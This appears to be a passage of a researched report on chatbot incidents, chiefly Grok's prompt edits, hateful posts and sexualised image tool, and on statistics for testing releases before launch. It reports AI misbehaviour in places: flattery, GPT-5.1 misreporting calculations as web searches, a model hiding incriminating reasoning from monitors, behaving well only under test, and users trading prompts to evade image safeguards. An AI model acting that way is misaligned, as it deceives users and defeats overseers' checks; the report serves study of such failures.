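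In the early hours of 14 May someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to questions about a baseball player, taxes and a picture of a dog. When users complained, it apologised and then returned to the subject. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to make an "unauthorized modification". The company restored the previous prompt.

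On 15 May Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, which had reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. The evidence is weak, because the reported wording came from Grok itself and chatbots can invent such details. xAI did not say whether the edit and the Holocaust reply were connected.

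After the May incident, xAI promised to review prompt changes so that no employee could make one alone, to set up a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub. The next serious incident came less than two months later.

### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". On Sunday the company uploaded new instructions to GitHub. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* quotes another, that replies "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

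On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and claimed that people with Jewish surnames often appeared in extreme left-wing activism. It also posted instructions for harming Will Stancil, a political commentator. Many users were trying to provoke it, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

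xAI switched off the bot's replies that afternoon and apologised in the night of 11 to 12 July. By its account, the trouble began at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July with an update to code "upstream" of the bot, the part of the surrounding program that prepares the text the model receives. The update accidentally reactivated a set of old instructions and added them to the prompt. They remained in use for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the replies at about 3:13 PM on 8 July. The company said that the language model was not at fault and that its other Grok services were unaffected.

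To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad replies stopped. They identified three lines as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third instructed it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

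The instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when Grok is answering a joke, but under a post that praises Hitler, it means replying in the same spirit. That reply then becomes part of the thread, which the model receives as context for the next person's question. xAI found that the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. Bing Chat's hostility had probably built up in a similar way in private sessions, but on X anyone could add to the thread. Grok's users could draw out such replies just by setting the tone, without dictating the words as Tay's users had to.

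xAI deleted the old instructions and reworked the program that had added them. Before turning the replies back on, it simulated the threads that had produced the worst posts and checked that the new version answered them acceptably.

### What outsiders could check

Musk gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This fits the line about tone, which would have made the bot follow its users' lead. But Musk emphasised the people who manipulated Grok, while the company's later statement emphasised an error in its own code.

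Outsiders could check parts of this story against the public record on GitHub. According to the logs, xAI added the line about politically incorrect claims on 6 July and removed it on the night of 8 July, but that line is not among the three that xAI blamed. The company may have removed it as a precaution before it knew the cause, or it may have considered the line part of the problem and left it out of the apology. Outsiders could not use the public record to confirm the main claim, that an update had added old instructions at 11 PM on 7 July, because the published prompt did not contain those instructions and people outside xAI learned about them only from the apology.

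The timing also doesn't fully fit xAI's account. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes an exchange, already in the news on Sunday 6 July, in which a user asked whether a particular group in Hollywood put subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes and pointed to Jewish executives. Amin (2025), in *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?*, reported the same replies at about 8 PM on Sunday, California time, some 27 hours before the update that xAI blamed. The user's question was leading, and the reply was much milder than Tuesday's posts. The reactivated instructions can explain why Grok became so much worse on Tuesday, but some of the antisemitism had an earlier cause.

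The instructions published on Sunday are an obvious possible cause. On Tuesday morning, while Grok's public replies were still enabled, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that users blamed the instructions for a shift to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Musk's announcement on Friday suggests that xAI had also made other changes, and the company has not published enough to separate their effects.

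Grok's posts about the incident are poor evidence. At about 6 PM Eastern time on 8 July, the bot posted that "an earlier model iteration" was to blame, which contradicts xAI's statement that the model was not the cause. An hour later, the account posted that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts. If xAI had disabled the bot's replies at 6:13 PM Eastern (3:13 PM Pacific), an employee probably wrote this second post. Readers could not easily tell, because the company and the bot were using the same account.

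### Why an edited instruction needs the tests of a new model

The model receives the system prompt in every conversation, so a new instruction can change its replies as much as retraining can. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tested Grok with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July the edits had moved its answers to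 the right on more than half the questions. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt did not override everything the model had learned in training. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

This is better evidence than a collection of screenshots because the reporters asked the same questions each time while changing the instructions. It does not reproduce what happened on 8 July, when Grok's input also included hostile threads.

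xAI's apology describes how the company tests a new model for Grok. Engineers first evaluate the model alone. They then connect it to the bot, test the whole system, attack it deliberately and try the system prompt on the various kinds of people who use X. All of this begins with a new model, and the update of 7 July did not include one. xAI has not said whether anybody tested the update before it went live.

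A test would probably have exposed the fault. The ablations required engineers to reproduce the bad replies, and if they could do that on 9 July, they could have done it on 7 July. The company would have needed to run a few hundred recent threads, including offensive ones, through the old and new code and compare the replies.

Companies skip this testing because a day of it adds little to weeks of training but makes a quick prompt edit a hundred times slower. Engineers also know they can restore the old wording at once, but until they do, every user has the new version. Between 6 and 15 July, xAI changed Grok's instructions at least four times, which left no room for an A/B test lasting several days.

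A canary release for a bot like Grok would have to assign whole threads to one version. Assigning each user to a version works for a private chatbot, but several people may talk to Grok in the same thread, and they could get replies from different versions. The trial would limit how many bad replies the new version wrote, but not how many people could read them, since the replies would be visible to anyone on X.

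### What became of the promises

xAI had promised reviews to prevent unauthorised edits, but it had evidently authorised the instructions it published on 6 July. The company has not said whether a second person approved the 7 July update, which was a change to code. If nobody did, the new review rule was too narrow or staff ignored it. Otherwise, the reviewer failed to notice that the code would bring back old instructions, a problem that is much easier to spot in a program's output than in its code.

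xAI says that it observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. Round-the-clock monitoring should have caught the problem overnight. Even if staff noticed it just before noon, they left the bot running for more than three hours afterwards. They could have switched off the replies without knowing the cause and investigated later. Grok kept posting with the old instructions for about as long as Tay had been online in 2016.

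xAI may not have had enough people for the job. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays or illness. The monitoring team may have been separate from the safety team, but xAI has not said how large it was.

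Publishing the prompts worked better, because outsiders noticed a risky change within a day. The Verge reported the new line about politically incorrect claims on 7 July, the day before the worst posts. But xAI had no apparent procedure for acting on such a warning, and the published text was incomplete, as the reactivated instructions showed. To make publication a real check, a company would have to publish everything its program adds to a conversation, except users' words and search results.

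More problems followed within days. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, which it had planned before the incident. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. When they asked for an opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation and its fix, which was to edit the prompt again. The new text required answers to come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of past versions. Two years earlier, Bing Chat had also found press coverage of itself through web search.

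### An image tool open to everyone

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. People on X began posting photographs of women and children and asking Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok published the results in the same thread, where the person in the photograph and people they knew could see them.

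The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle, citing the same organisation, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, about one in 130 of that total. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites another analysis, which found that more than half of 20,000 images Grok made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

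These figures do not give the number of victims. Some of the adults were probably invented, others may have been users who had edited pictures of themselves, and one person may appear in hundreds of images. Even if a tenth of the three million images showed real people without their consent, that would be 300,000 images.

xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying users. A payment makes a user easier to identify, which may deter some people, but it does nothing to establish whether the person in a photograph has agreed. Virginia's lawsuit argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

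xAI announced limits on image editing for all users late on 14 January 2026, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). X said the limits would stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. CalMatters (2026) reported that xAI also blocked images of people in bikinis in places where generating them is illegal. Country-based limits protect people poorly here, because the user who edits a photograph and the person in it may live under different laws.

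Outside tests and complaints suggest that the limits had large gaps. Virginia alleges that people could still make such images in Grok's separate app and website, and that users openly traded prompts to get around the restrictions. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

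### The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both governments described the blocks as temporary and objected to the sexual images that Grok made of people without their consent. They acted without a long investigation and required better safeguards before they would restore access.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days, once its communications regulator accepted that X had added safety measures. The regulator said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, when its communications ministry had received a letter from X describing the steps the company was taking against misuse. The ministry called the return conditional and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

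The blocks put pressure on the company while it had only partly restricted the tool. They probably contributed to the wider limits of 14 January, along with other pressures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the change to pressure from European regulators, and California announced its own investigation on the same day. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most.

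### The British, European and American cases

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation. It welcomed the limits of 14 January but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom is therefore examining whether X considered the dangers before the release, as well as how it reacted afterwards.

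The case covers X but not xAI, because Ofcom decided on 3 February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. The act could therefore cover an image that Grok posts on X but not the same image if a user makes it in a separate app.

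In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from accounts the regulator controlled. Ofcom's October update does not give the results, but it reports that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected this, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the case remains open without a finding against X and that another update is due before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

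The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, after an official said the Commission was not convinced by X's measures. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists two duties under examination. X had to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and to send the Commission a special report before introducing functions with a critical impact on those risks.

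Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. It had earlier fined X €120 million over the platform's blue checkmarks and other matters, and Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X is contesting that fine in court with the US government's support. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that a new law will help much if the Commission does not enforce the existing one.

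California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and gave it five days to confirm the steps it was taking. He acknowledged the new limits but said their effect was unclear. A month later he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He said that stopping would not excuse what xAI had already done. California does not appear to have sued or settled since.

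Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. Its lawsuit uses Grok's published prompts as evidence, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is under age. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok.

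### Reversing an error, a product decision and a government block

An unauthorised edit is the easiest of these problems to reverse. In February and May 2025, xAI had the old prompt on file, everybody at the company who spoke publicly wanted it back, and restoring it took away nothing that users valued. xAI then had to limit who could make such edits and check that the old answers had returned. In February, they had not fully returned.

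xAI deliberately developed a "spicy mode" for explicit images and advertised it, and Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The company says it never accepted sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Both positions can be partly true, since a company can want a permissive tool without wanting everything that people do with it. But xAI's wish for a permissive tool affected how it responded. It could have switched off photo editing altogether in early January, which would have returned Grok to roughly its state before the December update. Instead, it restricted the tool in steps and kept as much of it as it could.

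Similarly, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on 8 July 2025, in the middle of a scandal, but a week later it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers. A company is likely to restore something it withdrew but still wants, so outsiders should repeat their tests after the publicity has faded.

A government can impose a national block without the company's consent and without knowing what caused the fault. Indonesia's block also cut off people who used Grok to check facts or write letters. A block does not change the model or its instructions, so the terms for lifting it matter more than the block itself. X told the Indonesian ministry by letter what it intended to do, but to know whether Grok had changed, the ministry would have to test the forbidden requests itself and repeat the tests after every update.

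## How large and what kind of trial would have shown each fault

A trial can miss a fault because it has too few conversations or the wrong kind. Companies can calculate the number they need fairly exactly, but choosing the right kind is harder and mattered more in most of the seven cases.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of conversations, and that the conversations are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not affect the others. The chance that a single conversation is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

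1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of showing a fault at least once, a trial needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the share of conversations in which the fault occurs. For a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000, that is about 3,000 conversations. A trial of 1,000 would miss the fault 37% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule in reverse. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, warns that seeing no cases does not prove a drug harmless, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

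BlenderBot 3's users flagged 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate in the first weekend. At that rate, a trial needs about 2,700 messages to have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. Meta's trial before the launch had over 9,000, so it was large enough to show that such replies occurred. A trial would need about 600,000 messages to have the same chance of finding a fault that appears once in 200,000.

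The formula assumes that somebody recognises the fault when it appears. Paid raters later judged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate, so a careful reader would need about 270 messages to find one. But users correctly flagged at most one in 20 of the inappropriate messages. A company that relied on flags would therefore need at least 20 times as many messages, or about 5,400.

Choosing which conversations to test can help far more than adding testers. Suppose 1% of sessions are long, and 10% of the long ones turn hostile while short ones never do. Only one session in 1,000 fails, so a random sample needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including a failure. If the company tests only long sessions, it needs 29. At two hours each, the length of New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing Chat, those 29 sessions would take 58 hours.

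A random sample with no failures is also weak evidence about a small group within it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies separately to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 3,000 random sessions contain no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 30 of those sessions were long, as many as 10% of long sessions could still fail.

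Seeing a fault once is often not enough to act on. The invented company with ten million users required at least ten flagged replies before its stop rule could halt a release, but its 1% stage produced only about four from long sessions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, a trial must be large enough to produce about 16 on average, which for that company means giving the new version to 4% of users instead of 1%.

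### Telling a worse version from an equally good one

A canary release has to show whether a new version fails more often than the old one, and small differences require large trials. Suppose the old version fails in 0.10% of conversations and the new one in 0.15%. The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it is real (80% power). The usual approximation for the size of each group is:

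n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With failure rates of 0.0010 and 0.0015, n is roughly 78,000 conversations per group. On average, the old version would fail 78 times and the new one 117 times. With only 3,000 conversations per group, the averages would be 3 and 4.5 failures, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

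Much smaller trials can detect large differences. If the new version fails in 1% of conversations instead of 0.10%, about 1,100 conversations per group are enough. Meta's live comparison of BlenderBot 3 with its improved successor was too small to reliably detect the difference it found, between flag rates of 0.15% and 0.07%. That would take about 27,000 messages from each version, several times as many as the comparison's 957 conversations contained.

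### Repeated checks and shared tricks

Operators of a canary release usually check the results every hour or every day and stop if the new version looks worse. This raises more false alarms than a single check at the end, because chance makes the new version look worse at some moments and better at others. If two versions are equally good, one test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the operator tests the accumulating data five times and stops at the first alarm, the risk is about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%.

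Measuring many faults also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of this when they searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new faults, so they allowed 0.5% for each. They also assumed that their search would detect a fault only if it appeared at least ten times. They could therefore expect to find any fault that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. Under the simple 3/p rule, the same sample would be large enough to find a single fault that occurred in about one reply in 233,000.

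If a company lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.5%, the comparison of 0.10% with 0.15% needs about 133,000 conversations per group instead of 78,000. For serious faults such as threats, it may be better to accept more false alarms, because a false alarm delays a release by a day or two, while a missed fault reaches every user. But staff who see a false alarm every week may start to ignore alarms.

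Rates of misbehaviour also drift when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, the drift is another reason to run both versions at the same time.

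More conversations help less if their outcomes depend on one another. Suppose one user in 1,000 triggers a fault in every conversation and nobody else ever does. A trial of 3,000 conversations by 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including such a user. If 300 people have ten conversations each instead, the chance falls to 26%.

When users share tricks, failures are no longer independent. An estimate of Tay's failure rate made before a user discovered the "repeat after me" command would have been reassuringly low. Once instructions were online, the rate depended on how many people had read them. A random trial can estimate how often users run into a fault by themselves, but not how fast they will tell others about it. To find tricks before the public does, a company needs people who try to break the bot, and it needs to read what users tell one another.

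### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Testing a model in 600,000 live conversations exposes users to any faults it has. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this by having the new model answer messages that people already sent to an older one.

Williams and colleagues chose the messages at random. An automated search looked for unfamiliar faults in the new model's replies, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each fault the researchers wanted to track. The researchers used the share of replies with a fault as their forecast for live use. After the release, they had real conversations with the new model graded in the same way to see how accurate the forecast had been.

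The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases, and only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The most prominent result, 92% accuracy for the simulation against 54% for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, rests on 13 changes across three releases. Each was a rise or fall, by a factor of at least 1.5, in the real rate of some kind of forbidden content. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts could not show a change because they had drawn no unacceptable replies from any of the models. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

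When smaller changes are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 of 27 changes, while the difficult prompts gave the right direction for 16. In five of its seven errors, the simulation predicted a fall but the real rate rose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The largest of these five was for forbidden sexual content. The simulation predicted that it would become rarer with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

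For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable method after seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved simulation, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the figures they compared the simulation with, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

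Even then, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The simulation was closer than that assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these larger changes, but it cannot tell before a release which categories will have them.

OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of about 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate was ten cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or just under seven. Some errors were about ten times as large. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulator and the live service, which engineers can reduce. Without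 those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a fault at that rate would appear once on average, but 37% of the time it would not appear at all.

The search for unfamiliar faults found one, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 did calculations in the browser and presented them as web searches. The researchers ran the search in retrospect and concluded that it would have found the fault before GPT-5.1's release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the fault was fairly common and was the only new one they knew of. Among the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4, the one for this fault was also the least accurate, so a method that finds a fault may not predict how common it will be.

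Simulation has the advantage that models seldom recognise it as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from conventional test sets. Simulation is therefore less likely to give misleading results for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Williams and colleagues also tried a version that outsiders could use. They replaced OpenAI's private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on the public conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. A regulator or university could therefore get a rough forecast without a company's private data if it had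 access to the new model before release.

### What a replay leaves out

The replayed conversations contain the old model's replies, so if the old model stayed calm for 14 turns, the new model writes the fifteenth reply in a calm conversation. Bing Chat probably grew hostile because it was continuing its own increasingly irritable replies. A replay would have shown the first irritable reply but not the escalation that followed.

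The simulation also stops at the new model's reply, so it cannot show how a user would react. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That finding concerns rates across ordinary traffic, and it could be true even if a few long conversations went badly wrong. One reason for caution is that the simulation underestimated emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. It forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 12.6 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 32.1. Such dependence develops over many turns, which may explain part of the error, although differences between the simulator and the live service may also have contributed.

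After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It advises that tests should match the length of real use.

Old conversations also lack attacks that users have not yet invented and uses of features that did not yet exist. Nobody could have replayed requests to edit photographs before Grok had a photo editor. A new chatbot has no old conversations to replay, and a related bot's may be a poor substitute, as XiaoIce's would have been for Tay.

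Chatbots that use outside tools need more preparation, because a replay must not send real emails or delete real files. In a test on programming tasks inside OpenAI, another model simulated the tools' responses, and a grader tried to pick the real recording from pairs of one real and one simulated. At first, the grader picked the simulated recording only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the program files, past tool responses and live services it could read but not change. A replay of Bing Chat or Grok would have needed similarly realistic search results.

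The graders for deception and similar faults read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. In a simulation OpenAI ran for that release on over 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT‑6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but part of such a fall could come from a model's reasoning revealing less. Graders of insults or flattery do not have this problem because those faults appear in the reply.

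Of the seven cases, the GPT-4o update would have suited deployment simulation best, because OpenAI had plenty of earlier conversations and flattery shows in a single reply. But OpenAI would have needed a grader for sycophancy, which its ordinary tests lacked.

### Finding faults that nobody has named

One way to find an unexpected fault is to look at how users respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Without being told which faults to expect, the models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar problems together.

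ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one such conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked about its epicentre. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, when the user objected, insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Bing Chat argued with a user about the date in a similar way, and a search for frustrated users would probably have found that conversation too. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer of further help. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a grader that saw one reply at a time would have had no reason to flag any of them.

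Doubling the rate makes the search more efficient but not complete. If 1% of all conversations contain a violation and 2% of those with worsening moods do, a reviewer reads on average 50 conversations instead of 100 to find one. Users who are pleased with a bad reply do not become frustrated, so this search could miss flattery, as OpenAI's approval ratings did. One of Sheahan's examples, about a user who wanted to make a girl cry, was found because the user became anxious, although the advice would have hurt someone else.

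The method also needs live users, so it can shorten an incident but cannot replace tests before release. It would be most useful during a small canary release. It depends on recent progress in models, whose judgements became more accurate with each generation from OpenAI's o1 to o3 to GPT-5. Microsoft could not have used it in 2022, although its staff could have read complaints themselves.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

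Some faults are so rare that they may not appear in a million conversations, yet a service that answers billions of messages will still produce them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate this risk from a small test. A model's replies vary, so the same prompt may produce a harmful reply only once in a million attempts. The researchers measure this probability for each prompt, even if no harmful reply has appeared, and study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

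They found that this growth often follows a regular pattern:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Q(n) is the chance of a harmful reply that only one prompt in n exceeds, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has a chance of at least 10^−6 of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks to −2.67 at 10,000 prompts and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, although the company saw no harmful replies in its test.

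Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their main tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can still separate a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

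Small probabilities also accumulate over many prompts. If each of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question may therefore get a harmful reply even if no single wording reliably produces one.

The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach after seeing what works, as Tay's users did. The largest deployments they examined were about 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular chatbot receives far more traffic than that.

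Other researchers estimate the probability of a specific rare event. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly pause the model mid-reply and devote more of the remaining computation to the replies that seem likely to end in the fault. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose inner workings testers cannot see, and reports that the estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. All these methods require someone to define the fault first, so they would suit a company worried about instructions for poison gas but would not have led OpenAI to discover the goblins.

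### Which checks would have shown each fault

The table gives a judgement on whether each practice would have revealed the fault before the company or the public discovered it. A practice can be worthwhile even if the answer is no. Private replies, for example, reduce the harm to bystanders without making a fault easier to find.

| Case | Practice | Earlier discovery? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
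| Tay | Invited trial | Possibly | Microsoft's invited users had little reason to abuse the bot, and even hostile users took hours to find the command |
| Tay | Posting limit | Probably | At ten posts a minute, one employee could have read them all and seen the dictated abuse within minutes |
| Tay | Private replies | No | The command would have worked in the same way, with a smaller audience |
| Lee Luda: prejudice | Invited trial | Probably | The beta test did reveal hateful replies, but Scatter Lab treated each as a separate error |
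| Lee Luda: prejudice | Test for the trait | Probably | Questions about minorities would have drawn hateful replies made of ordinary words, which a word list misses |
| Lee Luda: consent | Any test of replies | No | A reply can reveal an address, but not whether its writer agreed to this use |
| BlenderBot 3 | Invited trial | Possibly | Meta's trial revealed some rude replies, but its users were much friendlier than the public |
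| BlenderBot 3 | Test for the trait | Probably | Raters could have checked answers to several hundred questions about religious groups and elections |
| Galactica | Invited trial | Probably | Scientists would have recognised errors in their own fields and asked about subjects the team had not expected |
| Galactica | Test for the trait | Probably | If one article in ten contains an invented reference, 29 articles are enough to find one |
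| Bing Chat | Long-session tests | Probably | If one long session in ten turns hostile, 29 are enough |
| Bing Chat | Reading complaints | Probably | A user in India described the hostility eleven weeks before the preview |
| GPT-4o update | Larger A/B test of approval | No | More users would only have measured their liking for the model more precisely |
| GPT-4o update | Test for the trait | Probably | The flattery was common and visible in single replies |
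| GPT-4o update | Reading complaints | Possibly | The strange emails in March concerned earlier versions, and many of the writers were delighted |
| Goblins | Test for the trait | Possibly | Counting words would have revealed the rise, but nobody had a reason to count these |
| Goblins | Reading complaints | Possibly | Complaints about GPT-5.1's tone led to the first count, but not to the cause |
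| Grok: instructions | Canary for prompt changes | Probably | The faults of May and July were common; the February edit affected few questions and would have been harder to find |
| Grok: instructions | Reading complaints | Probably | Before the worst posts in July, journalists had reported both antisemitic replies and a risky new instruction |
| Grok: images | Test for the trait | Probably | A few requests to undress people in photographs would have shown what the tool allowed |
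| Grok: images | Private replies | No | The tool would have made the same images, although fewer people would have seen them |

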